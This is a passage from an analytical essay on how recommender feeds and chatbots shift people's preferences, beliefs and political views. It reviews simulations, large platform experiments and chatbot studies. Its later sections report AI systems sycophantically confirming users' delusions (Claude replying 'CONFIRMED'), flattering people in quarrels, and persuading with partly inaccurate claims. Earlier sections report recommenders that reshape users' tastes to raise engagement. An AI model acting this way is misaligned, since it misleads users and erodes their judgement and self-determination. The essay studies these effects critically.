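2. Train a model to estimate each user's current preference vector from her history. Nobody can observe the vector, so the researchers assume a rule that links it to behaviour: the higher an item scores, the more likely she is to pick it. The model learns by using this rule to predict her recorded picks.
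3. Let the new recommender choose a list of items, and use the model to simulate her pick.
4. Add that pick to her history and repeat, to see where her preferences go.

The researchers also needed a baseline for how preferences would have changed without the system. They used a recommender that chooses items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then trained a penalised system to maximise the sum of three scores for the items a user picked, based on her preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with the random recommender. If the system converts her to different preferences, the second and third scores fall.

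These are the average totals when the researchers trained the systems directly on their simulated users:

| Preferences used to score the items picked | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty moved users' preferences towards a single point. It got the most engagement, but with items that users would have scored below zero under their initial preferences. The myopic system moved their preferences in the same direction, but less far.

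The penalised system did much better on the second and third scores, but the researchers had trained it to, so the effect on engagement is more informative. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than without the penalty, and lower even than with the myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on advertising. When they trained both long-horizon systems on their estimated model of users, as a real company might have to, the loss was 14 per cent.

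The estimates ranked the systems correctly but were too high for the worst one, the unpenalised long-horizon system. Its estimated combined score was 8.91, and its true score was 6.33.

Carroll and colleagues studied only simulated users, and designed them so that shifting their preferences would increase engagement, because users with certain tastes chose less randomly and were easier to engage. This may not be true on real platforms. In 2022 the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

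Another weakness is the assumed rule linking preferences to picks. The estimates held up when the researchers used a somewhat mistaken rule. But a real user may stop on a clip because her spouse has started talking to her, and under that rule, this would count as a sign of her tastes.

The baseline is the hardest part to defend. Without a feed, people's tastes don't develop through a stream of random clips, and Carroll and colleagues offer that stream only as an approximation. Preferences also don't always develop well on their own. Suppose Vasanti regarded her husband's violence as part of a woman's lot, and a feed helped her see that it was wrong. The feed would have moved her away from both her initial preferences and her "natural" ones, and the penalty would count that change against the feed.

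### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence instead of penalising it. Under their *bounded influence* constraint, designers choose a baseline and measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. The gap may not exceed a cap at any step, and the sum of the gaps over all steps may not exceed a budget.

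In the example of cookery and politics, if the baseline is a feed that shows only cookery, five political clips put the woman's taste for politics 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10 points above it, a total of 30. With a cap of 3 on each gap and a budget of 10 for the total, the feed could show her one political clip among the five. Even if that clip came first, the gap would be 2 after each of the five clips, which adds up to exactly 10. A second political clip would raise the gap to 4 and break the cap. The constraint therefore allows some influence where a rule that every self must approve might allow none. The baseline can also be chosen to suit the setting, and for teaching software Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor.

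The formula's cap is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far a person may ever be from the baseline, so a gradual change over ten years could exceed it just as a sudden one would. The formula also compares average preferences. If preferences are vectors, a feed that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could leave the average unchanged and pass the test.

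Bounded influence is one of five constraints in their proposal. Another is that a system must not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate on average. That would protect Bob from conspiracy theories and still let Diana's trainer nudge her, two cases that can't be told apart by reward alone. A third is that people must not regret how things went, judging by the preferences they end up with. Bob would have no such regrets once converted, so this constraint would do little to protect him without the one about beliefs.

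Kanwal and Tran report no experiment, and they leave others to choose the cap, the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance. If the activist's clips were all accurate and she has no regrets, whether her feed changed her too much could depend largely on how much change its designers chose to allow.

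## What experiments on feeds have found

Simulated users' tastes can change only in ways their designers allow, so showing what feeds do requires experiments on real people. In a typical experiment, researchers change some users' feeds, leave others' alone and compare the two groups. Several of these experiments were very large, but only a few came close to measuring what people wanted. In the others, researchers counted actions such as voting or asked about beliefs and opinions.

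### Small effects on millions of people

On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the faces than among those who saw no message. The message without the faces had no detectable effect.

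The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 280,000 of them indirectly, through close friends of the people who saw it. The average effect was small, but the total was far larger than the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so they can't be used to tell whether the message changed anyone's political preferences.

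For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of friends' emotional posts from users' feeds in a notorious experiment on 689,003 people. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that when users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by a tenth of a percentage point. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to about a third of a point on an IQ scale. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the researchers as saying that, at Facebook's scale, even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

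Word counts are weak evidence about mood, since people may write more gloomily to match their friends without feeling worse. The experiment caused an outcry mainly because Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

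### The number beside the programme

Some recommenders display a prediction of how much the user will like an item. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether that number affects how much people say they like it. In laboratory experiments, they showed participants predicted ratings for television programmes and deliberately set some of the predictions too high or too low. After watching a programme, participants gave ratings that were shifted towards the number they had seen. In a further experiment with jokes, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

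This can also distort the recommender's estimates. In an invented example, a viewer who would normally give a programme three stars gives it 3.5 because the site predicted 4.5. The site records an error of one star instead of one and a half, so it overestimates how much she likes such programmes.

A rating given after watching is better evidence of a preference than a click, because the viewer knows what she is judging. But if she is unsure how many stars a programme deserves, a recommendation may change her rating without changing how much she enjoyed it. The same researchers addressed part of this problem in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). Randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for songs, and the effect remained even when participants had to listen to each song before naming a price.

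People answer more seriously when money is at stake, but the price they name is still a numerical answer, which is easy to sway even without a recommender, as in Sunstein and Thaler's road-safety example. A choice between two songs would be stronger evidence that the recommendation had changed which one people preferred.

### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

The biggest dispute is about politics. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a reverse-chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual algorithm.

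The chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by 21 per cent, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), a blog post by Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's positions on issues or in *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

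Two other experiments in the series also found no detectable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

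These results count against the idea that a few months of algorithmic ranking transform people's politics, but they are less informative about small effects. Eckles had expected effects of 0.02 standard deviations or less, and he points out that the margins of error on the survey measures were at least that large. He also notes that, in an unweighted analysis, people with the chronological feed knew slightly less about the news, by 0.035 standard deviations, which is an effect on belief.

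Users who kept the algorithm may also have seen a version that limited misinformation more than usual. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit misinformation about the election. It also found, in a separate dataset, that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in that period.

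This objection mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from untrustworthy content. It is a weaker explanation for why attitudes didn't change, because the two groups still saw very different feeds. But nobody can rerun the experiment with the ordinary algorithm of 2020, and the exact timing and effects of most of the emergency changes are not public.

Iyer relays two other possible explanations. Three months may have been too short, and participants' friends still used ranked feeds, which affected what those friends saw and shared. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

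### Switching X's algorithm on

The Meta participants had already been using algorithmic feeds when the experiment began. If a feed changes people's opinions early on and the change lasts, switching the feed off later may have no effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this possibility on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help.

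In the summer of 2023, researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either a chronological or an algorithmic feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who started on the same feed but stayed on it.

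| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but switching it off did not. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on a combined measure of policy views and opinions about current events. The group that began on the algorithmic feed was three times as large, so an equal and opposite effect from switching it off should have been easy to detect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

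Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones. It showed 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and would still have seen them after returning to the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left it. The 60 per cent estimate comes from a small group who installed a browser extension.

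On this explanation, switching the algorithm off comes too late because users already follow some of the accounts it showed them. The explanation also helps to account for the political effects that leaving a platform altogether can have, since leaving, unlike reordering the feed, cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

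The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers could have done so by turning the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, or by resetting some users' lists of followed accounts. No participant went through both changes, so the lasting effect that Nature Asia's notice describes is an inference from two different groups.

The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than those using the algorithmic one. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that an unmeasured trait could still explain it. Someone with a strong desire for control, for instance, might avoid the algorithm and also react to it differently.

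Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collects the views of four outside experts, who all praise the study's methods but warn against overinterpreting its results. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, notes that a seven-week study can't show the effects of years of exposure. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the participants were frequent users and that X keeps changing its algorithm. The philosopher Belén Laspra describes the results as shifts on specific issues, with no sign that people abandoned their political identities. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may need much longer to change.

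Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, thinks the effects arose because the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting. In another setting, the same kind of ranking might push people to the left. His explanation fits what Zuboff calls radical indifference, since a company could shift its users' politics without caring in which direction. The experiment measured what the algorithm promoted but not why, so it can't show whether he is right.

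It is also unclear how much of the change was in preferences. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, which is closer to a measure of preference than anything in the Meta studies. But a user who ranks crime higher after seven weeks of posts about it may just believe that there is more crime. She may still want the government to deal with whichever problem is worst, as she did before.

### Reordering hostile posts

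Switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024.

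A language model scored political posts on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. Participants' feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each version of the experiment had its own control group.

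Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the less hostile feed, and more while using the more hostile one, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

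*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings favoured posts likely to appeal to supporters of both parties, and one added reliable news. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X, but only on desktop computers. Across the five rankings combined, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and a broader index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations.

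Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and fell by a similar amount on Facebook, so a company can sometimes make its feed less divisive without losing much of its users' time. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the rankings had no detectable effect on their wellbeing or knowledge of the news.

The two studies show that the order of posts can change how people feel about their political opponents. Those feelings can affect whom people want as friends or neighbours, and the polarisation index included questions about this. But someone can feel two degrees warmer towards the other party and still want the same policies and election result as before.

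### Do people get the feed they would choose?

A feed can fail people without changing their preferences, by giving them something other than what they want on reflection. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the experiment in which most participants set binding limits on their own screen time. They also paid some of the roughly 2,000 participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media and similar apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day.

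After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. The economists concluded that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it today makes people want it more tomorrow. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, though that figure depends on their model of how people plan.

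The persistence is modest evidence that preferences shifted, because the behaviour partly outlasted the influence that caused it. Some participants may instead have learned that they missed the apps less than they expected, which would be a change in belief rather than preference. Either way, the habit came from using the apps in general, and the experiment didn't show how much the ranking contributed.

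Milli and colleagues came closer to testing the ranking itself. In February 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users posts from their own engagement-ranked and chronological feeds and asked about each post. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Posts hostile to the other side made up 46 per cent of the political posts in the ranked feed and 38 per cent in the chronological feed.

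The researchers then worked out what a feed ranked by users' own answers would look like. It contained less anger and hostility but risked showing people less from the other side. Giving users what they say they want may therefore conflict with exposing them to opinions that might change their minds. This matters for the reasons-based view of autonomy, on which people need to keep the ability to reconsider.

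In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a different gap between behaviour and preference. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks while other students kept using theirs, and how they valued a deactivation that would include the other students too. The students knew their answers might have real consequences.

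| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

Many students wanted TikTok mainly because everyone else was on it, so the first row alone is a misleading measure of how highly they valued it. The researchers estimated that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

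This can happen without an algorithm changing the students' preferences. A student can consistently rank "nobody uses it" above "everyone uses it", and both above "everyone uses it except me". The platform has changed her options by making it lonelier to stay away. Neither usage data nor a screen-time limit can reveal this ranking, because she would get her first choice only if she persuaded her friends to leave too. The study covered students and a four-week break, so it doesn't show that most adults would vote to abolish these services.

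### What a direct test would need

The findings that bear most directly on preferences are the changes in ratings and prices, the new policy priorities on X, and the habits that persisted after Allcott and colleagues' payments ended. Each has another plausible explanation. Milli and colleagues and Bursztyn and colleagues also studied preferences, but they asked whether platforms satisfy existing preferences, not whether platforms change them. None of the experiments tested Carroll and colleagues' concern that a system may change users' preferences because the changed users engage more.

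To test whether a video feed can give people a taste for politics, researchers could recruit people who had never used it and randomly assign them to three groups: one with no feed, one with a feed that maximises only the next click, and one with a feed trained to maximise viewing over several months. The group without a feed would provide a real baseline, which Carroll and colleagues had to approximate with random clips. If the feed trained to maximise long-term viewing changed people more than the next-click feed did, that would be evidence that planning ahead makes a difference.

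*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform's campaign for a social good. Users' engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and had changed what it showed them. Researchers therefore can't rely on what people watch in a feed to show that an influence has changed them, because behaviour that continues after the influence stops may result from a change in the software.

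A better measure would be a choice away from the feed, such as between a free cookery class and a ticket to a political debate. Participants would face this choice before the experiment, at the end, and some months later, after the researchers had closed the participants' accounts and cleared the lists of people they followed. To separate wants from beliefs, the researchers could give all three groups the same accurate information about politics before they chose. If the long-horizon feed group still chose the debate more often, the most likely explanation would be that their preferences had shifted.

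Showing that a feed had changed participants' interests or opinions would not establish whether it had reduced their self-determination. The researchers could ask participants whether they were glad of their new interest, then explain how the feed had encouraged it and ask again. Christman's account predicts that some would feel alienated from the interest once they knew. The researchers could also show participants good arguments against their new opinions and compare how seriously each group took those arguments.

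Such a study would have to be large because the effects are probably small. It might also have to assign whole groups of friends together, because the voting experiment showed that influence spreads between friends. Participants would need to consent, and people who know that a study is about changing their tastes may try to resist. However, Piccardi and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part, and most still noticed nothing.

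## Chatbots and assistants as influences on judgement

A chatbot responds to a question, whereas a feed shows things to people who may not have been looking for anything. The chatbot's user describes her problem, often in more detail than she would give a colleague, and gets a single answer written for her instead of ten links or a string of posts by different people. If she objects, it replies to the objection. She can then ask it to take the next step, such as writing a message or buying a ticket. In a few minutes, a chatbot can affect what she believes, what she thinks matters and what she does, and she will have asked for its help each time.

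### What people ask a chatbot to decide

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models did the reading, so that no researcher saw a user's words. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone "disempowered" in one of three ways. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

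- **Beliefs.** The chatbot leads her to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgements.** She knows what the forest is, but the conversation pushes her into putting economic needs first, against her own values.
- **Actions.** She wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so she sends officials a comment that the chatbot drafted and that doesn't express her position.

Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values. The researchers therefore measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe, and not the harm itself. Anthropic published the rates of severe cases:

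| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates also varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

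All these figures are rough. When the researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. They also assessed each conversation on its own, so they couldn't follow a user over time.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

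Among conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed above average where they had apparently come to believe something false. Users who rate conversations may not be typical. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to mark the conversation down.

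Anthropic stresses that these users were not "being passively manipulated". They asked what they should do or whether they were wrong, and accepted the answers with little resistance. For value judgements and actions, this finding follows largely from the definitions, because those categories consist of people handing over judgements and decisions. The finding is more informative about beliefs, where the rating depends mainly on what the chatbot does. There too, users usually sought validation and built on it, but Claude supplied it, and sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism. In some conversations, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

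### Handing over a decision willingly

People often let others decide for them, as when a patient leaves the choice of technique to her surgeon or a diner asks her husband to order. Gerald Dworkin argued that wanting to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army doesn't by itself make someone less autonomous. On the hierarchical account, the same is true of a user who wants a chatbot to write her difficult messages and endorses that desire. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself. They think losing a skill isn't either, as long as the person didn't need it to see the world accurately and act on her values. For example, hardly anyone is worse off because they rely on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars.

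Joseph Raz's theory of authority helps distinguish good deference from bad. Roughly, a person has reason to follow someone else's directions if she would then act better on the reasons she already has than if she relied on her own judgement. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A good chatbot could easily pass this test for a tax form, but it would struggle with whether a user should leave her partner, partly because it has heard only her side. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the potential false beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Even if the chatbot's advice were sound, many people would think the decision ought to be hers.

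A user can also decide what to do and ask a chatbot only for help doing it. If she has decided to apologise to her sister and asks for help with the wording, she can read the draft and tell whether it says what she meant. She can't check an answer about whether she owes the apology in the same way, because she had no answer of her own to compare it with. Help with wording can still go wrong, as it did for the users who regretted sending their messages. Some of them wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me", which is almost exactly the alienation that Christman's historical account treats as the mark of an inauthentic desire.

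Delegation can also become hard to reverse. John Stuart Mill thought that people could not use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified respecting their choices. Few chatbot users give up anything close to that much freedom, but about 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance, including some in which people asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the people with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from anyone else. Because their alternatives were poor, their choice to ask a chatbot is weak evidence that the arrangement suits them. The chatbot may still be right to answer, since someone in an acute crisis may need clear instructions more than practice at deciding.

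Willingly delegating a decision is an exercise of self-determination when the person could judge the result, could take the decision back, and has kept for herself the questions only she can settle. Real delegation also requires a judgement that may differ from her own, as a friend's may. If a chatbot tends to agree with whoever is asking, it repeats her own opinion and she mistakes it for an independent one.

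### Flattery and making amends

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by comparing eleven leading models with people. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

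They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm what participants had done or to disapprove of it. The table shows how the people who got the sycophantic version differed from the rest on seven-point scales.

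| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, the live chat made people feel 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, three-quarters of participants who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had been flattered. A warm, human style made no difference to either outcome. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not help either, although they trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

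The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Without one, the experiments can't separate how much flattery made people surer of themselves from how much criticism made them less sure. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the critical chatbot may have talked some people into apologising when they had done nothing wrong. Still, the researchers assigned the two versions at random, so the two groups had similar quarrels to discuss. How sure people were afterwards therefore depended partly on a software setting that had nothing to do with the quarrel. On a reasons-based view, this is a loss of autonomy, even if a few people ended up with the right answer.

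Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". Flattery does more damage when people think its source is impartial, because they don't discount it as they would a friend's. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings or want users to return have a reason to leave the flattery in. The psychologist Anat Perry, quoted in Neuroscience News' *How AI “Sycophancy” Warps Human Judgment*, thinks current market incentives are unlikely to produce solutions. Companies can resist this incentive, however. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sharma and colleagues found that a model Anthropic uses to score replies in training neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

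### Changing people's minds in conversation

Chatbots can also argue with their users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

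Chats with an AI model, which lasted nine minutes on average, moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group. They were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to supply information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral outlook were less persuasive than information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model about the person in advance, including their age, politics and initial reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

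Every model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could already respond to what the participant had just written, so this small figure measures only what personal facts add to a conversation. Tailoring replies to the participant may add quite a lot, as the advantage of conversation over a fixed message suggests. The figure may therefore conflict less than it seems to with Salvi's debate experiment, in which GPT-4 beat human opponents only when it had such facts.

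The same month, Hause Lin and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) in *Nature*. In 2024, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported one of the presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found AI more persuasive than experts, in a study that compared it with ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

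Changing one's mind because one has learned something seems to pose little risk to self-determination, and the hierarchical, historical and reasons-based accounts all allow for it. But what people learned from the models was not always accurate. Fact-checks rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The models resembled Gorin's politician in that their use of evidence depended on whether it persuaded people. The accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. The most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues could find would move opinions by an estimated 16 points, with 22 claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes, and nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since a model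 told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. Outside an experiment, few people may want to argue about housing policy with a chatbot for nine minutes, and the researchers regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their findings.

People who would never ask a chatbot for its politics may still be influenced by one that helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had slanted towards one answer. These participants wrote more in favour of that answer and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice the slant. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*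 (2025), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift on topics such as the death penalty. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent it.

A sentence suggested by a writing assistant works much like a default setting. The writer can delete it, but accepting it takes one keystroke. Once it is in her text, she may treat it as her own view. She asked only for help with her prose, and she never weighs the suggestion as she would an argument in a debate.

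### How chatbots earn money

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free and cheapest paid plans see ads, while the more expensive plans have none. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. The company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. It says it labels each ad, keeps it separate from the answer, shows advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, and excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

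Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI's October announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, although The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted 83 countries. Advertising income reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August and $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported a rate of $3 billion by early December, but that figure projects the pace of Cyber Monday sales over a whole year. Google has also put ads in the AI-written summaries above its search results.

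Zuboff's model fits chatbot advertising well. A user who asks how to treat a damp wall gives details of her house to get an answer. When OpenAI uses the same details to choose an advertisement, they become behavioural surplus. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible ads, while a language model interprets the chat and suggests others. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how advertisers then compete in an auction. Chats are richer raw material than search logs because people tell a chatbot what they are trying to do and why.

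Zuboff's third premise is that competition pushes companies from predicting behaviour to modifying it. OpenAI says this will not happen to its answers, and it runs the system that picks ads separately from the one that writes replies. Users have to trust OpenAI on this, because they could not detect a slightly more favourable description of one product in any single conversation.

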